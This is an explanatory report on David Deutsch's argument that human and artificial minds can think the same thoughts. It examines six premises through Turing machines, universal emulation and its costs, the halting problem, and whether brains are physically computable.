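# Universal computation and whether human and artificial minds can think the same thoughts

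## The claim and the argument for it

The British physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, holds that humans and artificial general intelligences (AGIs) can think the same thoughts and differ only in speed and memory. An AGI here is a program capable of every kind of thinking that people are capable of. This report calls his view the same-range claim, after his phrase "the same range". Some people worry that an AGI could have thoughts that no human could ever have, just as humans have thoughts that insects cannot. Deutsch thinks this worry is mistaken.

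David Deutsch's shortest argument for the claim takes up two sentences of his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He writes that all thinking is computation, and that a computer whose basic operations form a universal set can reproduce whatever any other computer does. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalize. The argument needs about six premises, which range from a mathematical theorem to positions that philosophers have disputed for decades.

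Half of the claim, that an AGI can think whatever people can, is true by definition. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School published in 2012, Deutsch wrote that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not qualify as an AGI. The dispute is about the other half, whether people can think whatever an AGI can.

### Turing machines and universality

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. For each combination of a symbol under the head and an internal state of the machine, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following definite rules.

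Some Turing machines are universal, or Turing-complete. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) defines a universal Turing machine in the standard way, as one that can exactly simulate any other Turing machine on any input. To emulate another machine in this way, it takes a description of that machine along with the input and reproduces the machine's computation.

Physical computers only approximate a universal Turing machine, because they have finite memory and eventually break down. Deutsch made this point about the computer he was speaking on in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which the podcaster Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said the computer behaves exactly as a universal Turing machine would on any task that runs into neither limit.

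Universal computers are also cheap. Deutsch's washing machine contains one because manufacturers found it cheaper to program a general-purpose chip than to build a special circuit. He thinks the chip could run an AGI, though very slowly, if someone knew how to write one and attached enough memory. A universal machine can run any program but comes with almost none built in, and Deutsch told Pinker that the hard part is creating the knowledge to write the program.

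### Hardware and software

Deutsch gave a longer version of the argument in 2022, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. Patel asked why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch took "fundamentally intelligent" to mean capable, in principle, of all the same types of cognition, including science, art, falling in love, and being good or evil. His argument had two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

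The hardware half starts from the premise that brains are Turing-complete and so can run any computable program. He immediately qualified "any". He and Patel would probably both be dead in a hundred years, which limited how many conversations they could have. Some instances of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities) also couldn't be solved by any brain within the age of the universe. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ round trips, and a machine checking a billion of them a second would need roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe. Better methods are much faster than checking every route, but they would also take too long on a long enough list.

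Deutsch means by "any" that only speed and memory limit which programs a brain can run. Augmentation, which adds external or implanted speed and memory to a human mind, can raise both to the level of any other entity. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel immediately replied that he doubted anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily or so far.

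The same-range claim uses "can" in a weak sense. It concerns what a mind's makeup permits, so it could be true even if most people never think most of the thoughts open to them. Later in the interview, Deutsch said that a universal computer could not simulate the whole universe because it would not have enough time or memory, but he insisted that this kind of limit is different from a limit on computational capacity. He treated learning the same way. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin and never will, because he will never want it enough to do the work, but nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it.

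The software half concerns whether people can reach the same explanations as any other entity. Deutsch argued against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suspects that they can't. In Rees's view, just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, extraterrestrials may comprehend something that humans cannot, because their hardware suits concepts that ours does not. In that case, no brain add-on would help. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, meaning that a mind's makeup prevents it from grasping certain concepts or explanations.

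Deutsch answered with the example of someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. Like every other part, it connects to the rest of the brain through neurons that pass electrical signals and through chemicals whose concentrations vary. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and a person fitted with it could feel love. On this argument, specialized parts of the brain only perform computations, which other hardware could also perform.

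This repeats the hardware argument, since it concludes that a computer could replace any organ of thought. It doesn't settle whether a person with all the computing power they could use would grasp every concept. Deutsch himself guessed that an ape's brain could hold a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons to transfer the program, though he thought that doing so would be highly immoral. If he is right, an ape has more or less adequate hardware but doesn't understand quantum mechanics because it lacks the software. This raises the question of how we know that human software isn't also missing something.

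### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs on these premises:

1. Any universal machine can emulate any other, given enough time and memory.
2. A computer can compute whatever a mind does.
3. Running the right computation is enough for having the thought.
4. Human minds are universal machines.
5. A mind that can run a computation can thereby understand what the computation expresses.
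6. Technology can extend speed and memory, so limits in them are differences of degree.

An AGI has a particular thought by running a particular computation (premises 2 and 3). A human mind is universal, so it can emulate that computation (1 and 4), and technology can supply whatever time and memory the emulation needs (6). By running the computation, the human comes to understand what the AGI understood (5). The same reasoning applies to every thought an AGI can have, so a human can think all of them.

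Premise 1 is a mathematical result about ideal machines, whereas premise 2 rests on the physical Church–Turing principle, the claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system, including brains. Deutsch's 2012 essay infers from this principle that AGI must be possible. Premise 2 adds little to the argument for the disputed half of the claim, that humans can think whatever an AGI can, because an AGI is a program and everything it does is computation. It matters for the other half, that an AGI can think whatever humans can. That half is true by definition, but if some human thinking were beyond any program, nothing could meet the definition.

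Premise 3 is computationalism, the view that thinking is computation, so running the right program is enough to have a mind. For premise 4, *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) notes that many people master formalisms that are provably Turing-universal, and argues that they could not do this without being universal themselves.

Premises 3 and 5 are easy to confuse. According to premise 3, a thought occurs when the right program runs. Premise 5 adds that whoever runs the program has the thought. If premise 3 is true and premise 5 is false, a person who worked through an AGI's program by hand would produce a thought without having it. I think most of the argument's difficulty lies in the step from premise 3 to premise 5, because understanding is not a concept in the theory of computation.

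Deutsch does not present any of this as a proof. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he said nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, because we cannot prove things about what we cannot define.

### Four meanings of "the same thought"

The argument also relies on the phrase "the same thought", which has several meanings. It could mean that two minds give the same output for the same input, or that they follow the same procedure. It could mean that their thoughts have the same content, so that they are about the same things and represent them in the same way. It could also mean that the thinking feels the same to both. If a person and a program find the same proof, whether they had the same thought depends on which meaning is used.

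The theorem is that a triangle with two equal sides has equal base angles. Euclid's proof, as ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) describes it, extends the two equal sides and draws further lines to form additional triangles. A simpler proof bisects the angle at the top and shows that the two halves are congruent. TheMathPage's *Proposition 5* credits a cleverer proof, which needs no extra lines, to Pappus, who worked in Alexandria after Euclid. It compares triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with the same triangle read as ACB. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A is common to both readings, so the two readings are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

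*From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 2016), a history of the proof, quotes a passage about a computer that ran a problem-solving program on the same theorem. The program reportedly produced a more elegant proof than the one taught in schools, using a simpler construction. The story is hearsay, but it is good enough for an illustration. Suppose the program printed Pappus's proof, line for line.

Pappus and the program produced the same proof. If we compare only output, the claim that human and artificial minds have the same range of thoughts is hard to deny, because a person with enough paper and time could produce any symbols an AGI prints by following the same rules. But matching output is a low standard, since a lookup table with the proof stored in it would also meet it.

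Following the same procedure is a stricter requirement than reaching the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw this distinction for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation of a network is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. Two identical printed proofs can likewise have been found in different ways. Pappus may have pictured the triangle flipping over, while the program may have tried pairs of triangles until a congruence rule applied. A modest form of the same-range claim survives, because a person could carry out the program's steps if given a description of them. This doesn't show that anyone would have found those steps unaided.

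Pappus's thought had content, since it was about triangles, but it is much less clear that the program's symbols were about anything. If they weren't, Pappus and the program did not share a thought, however closely their outputs and steps matched. Deutsch needs the claim to hold for content because he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create understanding. Emulation guarantees matching outputs and steps, but premises 3 and 5 are needed to establish shared content.

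The claim is least secure for experience. Pappus may have felt a moment of understanding when he found the proof. Pinker told Deutsch that a simulation might carry out all the same processes with "no one home", since experience might depend on the stuff brains are made of, and he doubted the question could ever be settled. Deutsch replied with a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a brain's neurons one at a time. If experience faded while the computation stayed the same, he argued, something besides computation must have been going on, which he regards as dualism. He thinks subjective experience comes with the "general" in AGI. Even if he is right, it isn't obvious that a person who emulated the AGI with pencil and paper would feel what it felt.

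### What explanations add

Deutsch supports premise 5 mainly with a separate claim from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that can be understood. If an AGI's computation expresses an explanation, a universal explainer can both execute and understand it. He told Naval that "We can get to any idea", a kind of universality that the chip in his washing machine lacks.

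If people are universal explainers, they could understand an AGI's explanations without emulating the AGI. The computational premises would then serve mainly to answer objections about hardware. The universal-explainer premise also supports only part of the claim, because it covers explanations but not moods, sensations or whatever else a mind might contain. For those, Deutsch has only the argument about replacing the hardware for love.

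Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a similar idea. They define alien concepts as concepts that a machine relies on but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Under their strong principle of explanatory optimism, humans can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory, so none of its important concepts would be alien. They model the principle on Deutsch's view and on the universality of Turing machines, but they call it a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. They also leave open what an explanatory complexity class would be. Turing defined the class of computations and then proved that a single machine can perform all of them, but nobody has yet defined an equivalent class for explanations.

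## Universal machines and what emulation costs

Premise 1, that any universal machine can emulate any other given enough time and memory, is the only premise of the argument with a mathematical proof. The proof is constructive, since Turing wrote out the rule table of a machine that runs other machines from their descriptions. A small example shows how it works.

### A machine that adds one

Formally, a Turing machine is just four things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* lists them as a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state and a transition function δ. The transition function is the machine's rule table in mathematical form:

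δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

The tape starts blank except for a finite stretch that holds the input. The machine halts when it enters a state for which the table has no rules, a convention that the logician Emil Post introduced.

Suppose we want a machine that adds one to a binary number. By hand, you start at the right, change every 1 to a 0 until you reach a 0, and change that 0 to a 1. The machine needs three symbols (0, 1 and a blank, □) and three states. In q₁ the head moves to the right-hand end of the number, in q₂ it carries, and q₃ has no rules, so the machine halts there.

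| Rule | State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q₁ | 0 | 0 | right | q₁ |
| 2 | q₁ | 1 | 1 | right | q₁ |
| 3 | q₁ | □ | □ | left | q₂ |
| 4 | q₂ | 0 | 1 | left | q₃ |
| 5 | q₂ | 1 | 0 | left | q₂ |
| 6 | q₂ | □ | 1 | left | q₃ |

Each line below shows the whole tape as the machine runs on 1011, which is eleven in binary. The current state is written just to the left of the symbol under the head.

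| Step | Tape and state | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q₁1011□ | (start) |
| 1 | 1q₁011□ | 2 |
| 2 | 10q₁11□ | 1 |
| 3 | 101q₁1□ | 2 |
| 4 | 1011q₁□ | 2 |
| 5 | 101q₂1□ | 3 |
| 6 | 10q₂10□ | 5 |
| 7 | 1q₂000□ | 5 |
| 8 | q₃1100□ | 4 |

The tape ends up with 1100, which is twelve. The states serve as the machine's short-term memory. A 1 stays a 1 in state q₁ but becomes a 0 in state q₂, because q₂ means there is still a 1 to carry. Rule 6 only matters for numbers made up entirely of 1s, such as 111, which becomes 1000 and takes up one more cell. The same six rules work for a number of any length, as long as there is enough tape to hold it.

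### A machine that runs other machines

A rule table is a finite list of symbols, so it can itself go on a tape. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, used a simple code for this. A state becomes the letter D followed by As, so q₂ is DAA. A symbol becomes D followed by Cs, so the blank is D, 0 is DC and 1 is DCC. L and R stand for the two directions, and a semicolon goes before each rule. In this code the adding machine is:

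;DADCDCRDA;DADCCDCCRDA;DADDLDAA;DAADCDCCLDAAA;DAADCCDCLDAA;DAADDCCLDAAA

Turing then replaced each letter with a digit, which turns every machine into a whole number. The first rule above, without its semicolon, becomes 313232531.

The universal machine starts with such a string on its tape, followed by a double colon and then the other machine's tape and state in the same code. After step 5 of the example, the adding machine's situation was 101q₂1□, or DCCDCDCCDAADCCD. To carry out step 6, the universal machine goes through this cycle:

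1. It finds the current state and the symbol to its right, here DAADCC. This is easy because only states contain As.
2. It compares these letters with the beginning of each rule. Rule 4 begins DAADCD, which agrees for five letters and fails on the sixth. Rule 5 begins DAADCC, which matches.
3. It reads the rest of rule 5, which is DC, L, DAA: write a 0, move left, stay in q₂.
4. It writes out the new situation at the end of its tape, DCCDCDAADCCDCD, which decodes to 10q₂10□. Then it starts again.

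The universal machine has a fixed number of states, but the machine it emulates might have a million, with names a million letters long. Turing solved this by having the universal machine compare names one letter at a time. It marks a letter in each name, checks that they match and moves on to the next pair, so it never has to hold a whole name in its own state. The rest of its work is finding, comparing, copying and erasing letters.

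The universal machine's table contains no rules specific to numbers or carrying. If you swap the string for the description of a chess program, the machine plays chess using the same table. Premise 1 follows from this generality. A universal machine V is itself a Turing machine, so it has a description, and any other universal machine U can use that description to run V, along with whatever program V was running. V can run U in the same way.

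### The Church–Turing thesis

So far this is a theorem about Turing machines. To apply it to computers and rule-following in general we need the Church–Turing thesis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for a method to count as following definite rules. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, and it gives the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person could, at least in principle, carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. The thesis equates this informal idea with a formal one, calculation by a Turing machine. Nobody can prove the thesis the way one proves a result about Turing machines, because a theorem needs exact definitions of both ideas.

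The usual evidence for it is that very different attempts to define the idea exactly have turned out to be equivalent. The logician Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, which calculates by repeatedly substituting one expression for another. He also used recursive functions, which are built up from basic operations such as adding one, so that addition is repeated adding of one and multiplication is repeated addition. Neither definition involves a machine. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions on the positive integers, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly these functions too. Later definitions have all been equivalent to these. Giving the machine extra tapes, a two-dimensional tape or random choices doesn't let it compute any new functions.

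Agreement of this kind isn't conclusive. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error that all the definitions share. An earlier definition had been too narrow. The primitive recursive functions, introduced in 1923, might have seemed to include every function calculable by rule, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside the class in 1928.

Turing therefore argued for the thesis directly. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and he asked what such a person can do in a single step. They can distinguish only finitely many symbols, because symbols that are too similar get confused. They can take in only a few symbols at a glance, so nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. They can shift attention only a limited distance, and only finitely many of their states of mind affect the calculation.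 A machine can reproduce every step that a person with these limits takes. Turing admitted that all such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

Kurt Gödel objected to the assumption about states of mind, though he otherwise thought Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure was correct. He said that a mind constantly develops, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. Turing had a partial answer, which replaced the state of mind with a written note. The worker could stop after any step and leave instructions from which someone else could continue, so whatever mattered to the calculation must fit in the note. I find this convincing for someone who is following rules, but it applies much less to someone who is inventing them, and the fourth condition excludes insight by design. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that a computer can do everything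 a brain does, which would require the stronger physical Church–Turing principle.

### The cost in time and program length

Deutsch's claim allows for differences in speed, so it matters how much slower an emulation is than the original, and that depends on the machines. A machine with several tapes can read and write in several places at once, while one with fewer tapes has to spend many extra steps moving between those places. A single-tape machine can take on the order of T² steps to emulate T steps of a machine with several tapes.

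In 1966, Hennie and Stearns proved in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* that a second tape reduces this to the order of T log T, however many tapes the original machine has. If we ignore constant factors, simulating a billion steps then takes about 30 billion steps instead of a billion billion. At a billion steps a second, that is half a minute instead of 32 years.

Hennie and Stearns's machine keeps the contents of all the original tapes on parallel tracks of one storage tape and uses the other tape for copying. It slides the contents of each track so that the next symbol it needs is always in the same "home" column, rather than sending a head out along each track. Sliding a whole track every time would again take on the order of T² steps. They avoided this by dividing the columns on either side of home into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with spare room in each for overflow,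 so that most steps change only the nearest areas.

The emulation saves time because it rarely has to rearrange the large areas. A rearrangement that reaches the i-th area takes time proportional to 2ⁱ, but there are at most T/2ⁱ⁻² of them in T steps. Multiplying these cancels the 2ⁱ, so rearrangements of each size take a total time proportional to T. There are only about log₂ T sizes, so the overall time is proportional to T log T.

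Strictly, the theorem is about a two-tape machine designed for one particular original. The same technique works for a universal machine, which reads the original's description and needs at most C × T log T steps, where C depends on the original's rule table and number of tapes but not on its input. Arora and Barak (2006) claim more broadly in *Complexity Theory* that Turing machines seem able to simulate every physically realizable kind of computer with very little loss of efficiency, with quantum computers as a possible exception. An ordinary computer can still emulate a quantum one, but the best known methods take exponentially longer on some problems.

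Emulation also has a cost in program length. Take any piece of data x, and let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine U print it. For any other universal machine V there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

for every x. The reason is simple: U can run V's shortest program if we put an emulator for V in front of it, and c is the length of that emulator. You only need one Python interpreter however many Python programs you run.

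So no universal machine has a language that makes long descriptions much shorter in general. But c can be any size. Suppose an AGI can express some idea in a few lines, using concepts it has built up over years. A person without those concepts might need to take in most of the AGI first. By the theorem, this extra material has a fixed size and has to be taken in only once, but that could still take more than a lifetime.

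### How little universality takes

The adding machine has six rules. The encyclopedia article *Universal Turing machine* describes a universal machine by Yurii Rogozhin that needs only 22, with four states and six symbols. A universal machine can have fewer states if it has more symbols. Two states are enough with 18 symbols, but Claude Shannon showed that one state is never enough.

Rule 110 is simpler still. It works on a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and updates all of them at once. A cell holding 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. A cell holding 1 stays the same unless both neighbours are also 1, in which case it changes to 0. Starting from a single 1, the successive rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. In work published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal. In his construction, patterns that travel along the row carry the data, and their collisions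 do the computing. He had to start from a row filled with a repeating pattern that goes on forever in both directions, which provides more at the start than the blank tape of a standard Turing machine.

Simpler universal machines tend to be slower. Several of the small ones, including Marvin Minsky's from 1962, emulate a tag system, which repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. The tag system in turn emulates a Turing machine. For forty years the best known bound on the slowdown was exponential. Woods and Neary then found a way for tag systems to emulate Turing machines in time polynomial in the original running time. Neary (2008) gave the smallest machines then known that emulate T steps of a Turing machine in on the order of T² steps.

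These results support the same-range claim by making it easier to believe that brains are universal, since even very simple systems can be. They also make universality a weaker explanation of what people can do. Rule 110, a row of cells, has the same computational range as any AGI, but nobody thinks it understands physics. In these tiny systems nearly all the complexity is in the program, and the same may be true of minds.

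### Finite memory

All of these machines have unlimited tape or an unlimited row of cells, and no physical computer does. A machine with b bits of memory, counting everything in it that can vary, can be in at most 2ᵇ different states, because each bit is either 0 or 1. That is 8 states for 3 bits and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

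The number is enormous but finite, so such a machine, running without any input, must either halt or return to an earlier state within 2ᵇ steps. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever, because its state determines what it does next. So a sealed machine with fixed memory is not universal. Some numbers are too long for it to add one to, and some programs are too long for it to store.

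A computer is universal because you can add memory when it runs out. It doesn't need infinite memory, since any computation that finishes uses only finitely many cells. But it must be able to reach the memory you add. A chip that labels memory locations with 32-bit numbers can distinguish about 4.3 billion of them, so it can use more memory only if it has another way to reach it, such as reading from a disk one block at a time. A Turing machine doesn't have this limit, because it moves one cell at a time and never needs a label for its location.

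The same applies to people. Turing gave his machines a finite number of states because "the human memory is necessarily limited", and he put everything else on the tape, which stood for paper. In this model, a person working entirely in their head is a finite machine, and becomes universal with a pencil and a supply of paper. Premise 4, that human minds are universal machines, therefore relies on a modest augmentation. An AGI with fixed memory would also need external storage to be universal.

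### What emulation leaves out

Emulation reproduces a computation, but not everything a computer does when connected to the world. The most obvious omission is timing. A program that controls a car's brakes has to respond within a fraction of a second, and an emulation that runs a hundred times slower would give the same command too late.

An emulation also lacks the original's sensors and physical effects. A laptop could perfectly emulate the chip in Deutsch's washing machine, but it couldn't wash clothes. An emulation only matches the original if it gets the same input, so someone would have to supply the laptop with the readings that the chip normally gets from the machine's thermometer and water gauge.

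Some computer scientists have argued that Turing's model is a poor fit for anything that interacts with its surroundings. A standard Turing machine has its whole input on the tape at the start, whereas in a conversation what you hear next depends on what you just said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one alternative, Dina Goldin's persistent Turing machines, and a fierce debate in the early 2000s over whether such models compute more than Turing machines do. Yuri Gurevich holds that a Turing machine can simulate the input-output behavior of interactive step-by-step algorithms. In a more recent paper, Martin and colleagues make the weaker claim that Turing machines don't explain well how interactive computation works.

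The same-range claim is about thoughts, so it is compatible with most of this. But "differ only in speed and memory" is a slightly incomplete list of differences, because an AGI connected to a radar would have an input that people lack. Someone could read the same data as a column of numbers and would then have all the information, though it's debatable whether they would have the same thought about it.

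### The halting problem

Some problems are beyond every universal machine, however much time and memory it has. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, because one that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop the next day.

A general test for whether a program halts would be extremely useful. For example, it would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. One can easily write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds a counterexample. The program runs forever exactly if the conjecture is true.

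Suppose someone had such a test, a program H that takes the description of any program and an input, and always correctly prints either "halts" or "runs forever". We could then build another program, D, that takes the description of a program P and uses H to find out whether P would halt when given its own description as input. If H prints "halts", D loops forever. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

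Now suppose D is given its own description. If D stops, then H must have printed "runs forever", and if D runs forever, then H must have printed "halts". H is wrong in both cases, but it was supposed to be always right, so no such program can exist.

Turing's own proof was slightly different. His machines were meant to print digits forever, and he asked whether there is a general way to tell which of them get stuck. He knew of a short proof by contradiction, but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". So he described a machine that goes through all the machines in order and copies one digit from each that doesn't get stuck. Eventually it reaches its own number, where finding the next digit means working out what it is about to print and printing that, so it never gets any further.

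The proof holds for any program H that D can contain, however fast H is, however much memory it has and however cleverly it is written. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, the result therefore holds for every method that consists of following rules. *Turing machines* (Tamburrini, 1998) describes results of this kind as absolute limitations on computing agents. Some mathematical models, such as Turing's later oracle machines, escape the limit, but they assume a step that answers uncomputable questions and give no method for carrying it out.

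An AGI is a program, so it can't solve the halting problem either. It might well prove Goldbach's conjecture before we do, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. It leaves open how many individual cases anyone can settle. If people could solve the general problem, premise 2 would be false, but that wouldn't give a machine any thoughts humans couldn't have.

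## Whether everything a brain does can be computed

Premise 2, that a computer can compute whatever a mind does, depends on the physical Church–Turing principle, which is about simulating physical systems. Church and Turing did not establish this principle in 1936, although its name suggests they did and many writers have treated it as if they had.

### Following rules and obeying physical laws

The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by following definite rules. Brains also recognize faces, control breathing and come up with new ideas, which nobody does by working through a list of instructions. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis, says that Church's and Turing's arguments give no support to claims about simulating physical systems.

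One of his examples is a passage by the philosopher John Searle. Searle reasoned that a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, so by Church's thesis it can trivially simulate a brain. This assumes that the brain's activity can be described that way, which is the point in dispute.

Even if brains obey physical laws, it doesn't follow that everything they do can be computed. Savelyev (2018) points out in *Non-computability of human intelligence* that a law can be deterministic without being computable. For example, a lamp might flash on day n if the nth Turing machine eventually halts, and stay dark otherwise. Every flash would be fixed in advance, but no program could predict them all, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

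Copeland also rejects the AI pioneer Allen Newell's argument that the equivalence of Church's, Turing's and later definitions of calculation is a sign that they describe the most general kind of machine. These definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can work out by rote. Their equivalence is good evidence that they succeeded, but it isn't evidence about what other physical processes can do.

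Copeland calls this family of mistakes the Church–Turing fallacy, according to the blog post *The Church-Turing Fallacy*. It is easy to commit. In a second post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher who wrote the article on AI for an encyclopedia published in 2006 recalls being astonished to read in the printed book that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes". In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) concludes that the thesis does not support computationalism, which must be treated as an empirical hypothesis.

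### What Deutsch proved

Deutsch relies on both the 1936 thesis and a separate principle about physics, which he proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). The principle is that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computer "operating by finite means".

If classical physics is true, ordinary Turing machines can't satisfy the principle, because it requires them to simulate physical systems "perfectly". In classical physics a particle's position varies continuously. Writing down one position exactly could take infinitely many digits, but a Turing machine's tape has only finitely many symbols on it at any time. Deutsch argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, and described a quantum version of Turing's machine.

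*Deutsch's computer* describes the machine's tape as a row of qubits. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states that can also be in a combination of both, weighted by two complex numbers. A separate, finite set of qubits serves as the control, another quantity records the position on the tape, and every step applies the same quantum operation.

In his 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that the universality of computation was only a guess until the 1980s, when he proved it using the quantum theory of computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, he asserted without proof in his 1985 paper that the quantum machine can simulate every finite physical system. The two accounts differ partly over what there is to prove.

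Quantum theory describes n qubits by a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers, and any change in an isolated set of qubits multiplies this list by a kind of matrix called unitary. It is a theorem that a few simple operations on one or two qubits at a time, repeated in the right order, can come as close as you like to any unitary matrix. A universal quantum computer can therefore simulate, to any accuracy, any system that behaves like a finite number of qubits. An ordinary computer can do the same by storing the list and multiplying it by the matrix, but the list for 50 qubits contains about 10¹⁵ numbers.

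Deutsch's proof assumes that every finite physical system behaves like a finite number of qubits and that quantum theory is exactly true. No mathematical proof could establish these assumptions about the laws of physics, and physicists still have no tested quantum theory of gravity.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed a similar principle in the same year. Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir have combined the two into a weaker version, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether this version is true is an open question. Researchers often assume it. For example, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses the physical thesis to connect computer science with physics.

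For a brain, approximate simulation is probably enough. Molecules in warm brain tissue move at random, and this noise would disrupt any thought that depended on the fiftieth decimal place of a voltage. A simulation with errors smaller than the noise would still diverge from the original brain, because small differences can grow, but it would do something the original might just as well have done.

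Physicists today also can't simulate all of known physics. The Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. The standard way to simulate such a theory is to replace continuous space with a grid, but any grid, however fine, forces every left-handed particle to have a right-handed twin. The physicist David Tong jokingly argued from this that the universe isn't a computer simulation.

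The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, replies that whether known methods can simulate known physics is a different question from whether any method could simulate any physical process. He reports that methods for handling the problem exist, though nobody has proved they always work, and that some experts expect a good simulation of the full theory. The problem also has little to do with brains, because it arises from the weak nuclear force. The chemistry of neurons depends almost entirely on electromagnetism, which acts the same way on left-handed and right-handed particles.

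### A brain has finitely many states

A different argument needs much less from physics. It uses only the fact that a brain is small:

1. A brain takes up a limited volume and contains a limited amount of energy.
2. Such a region can be in only finitely many states that any measurement could tell apart.
3. In any short interval, what the brain does next depends on its current state, the signals coming in from the body and senses, and perhaps chance. The signals also come in only finitely many distinguishable varieties.
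4. A finite table could therefore list, for every state and every incoming signal, the next state and the outgoing signals, or the probability of each possibility.
5. A Turing machine can have any finite table built into its rules and can follow it, with the help of random numbers if necessary.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can hold at most about 10³¹ bits. A brain is slightly larger, so it has at most something like 2 to the power 10³¹ states, which is a finite number but far too many to list.

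The argument works even if the laws of physics are uncomputable. No program can match the lamp that flashes for halting machines over an endless run, but a record of its first million days is a list of a million yeses and noes, and some program prints exactly that list. The probabilities in the brain's table might be uncomputable numbers, but rounding them to enough decimal places would make no noticeable difference.

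Step 2 is the most vulnerable because the limits on how many states fit into a region come from theoretical work on quantum mechanics and black holes, and nobody has tested them directly. If a skull could hold infinitely many distinguishable states, the table would be infinite and the argument would fail.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because every finite task is computable in this sense. For example, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer to whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody knows which. Similarly, the argument shows that a program for a given brain exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

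A brain of fixed size can't keep gaining distinguishable states without limit, which answers Gödel's worry that a developing mind might have an ever-growing number of states. The extra information would have to be stored elsewhere, such as on paper, which corresponds to a Turing machine's tape.

### A table of every conversation

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives an argument about the Turing test that does not depend on the physics of the brain. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is.

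People decide that others are conscious after a short time, sometimes within seconds, so there must be some upper limit on how much information two people would exchange before one was satisfied that the other was conscious. Aaronson sets a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits, which would take about 40 billion years to type at ten characters a second and eight bits a character.

Imagine a table that lists every possible history of a conversation between two people, A and B, up to the limit, along with what B would do next in each case. A program with this table could take B's place. After each message from A, it would add the message to the history, look up B's response, give it, and add that to the history too.

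For a conversation of at most 20 bits, the table would have 2²¹ − 1 rows, or about two million. At 10²⁰ bits, the number of rows would have about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits. Nearly all the histories would be gibberish. The table is still finite, so the function that maps each history to B's response is computable.

Any finite string of symbols can be computed, so a program could produce any finite conversation, or all the theorems or poems a person writes in a lifetime. Someone who says that a computer could never do what people do must therefore mean something other than that the output is uncomputable.

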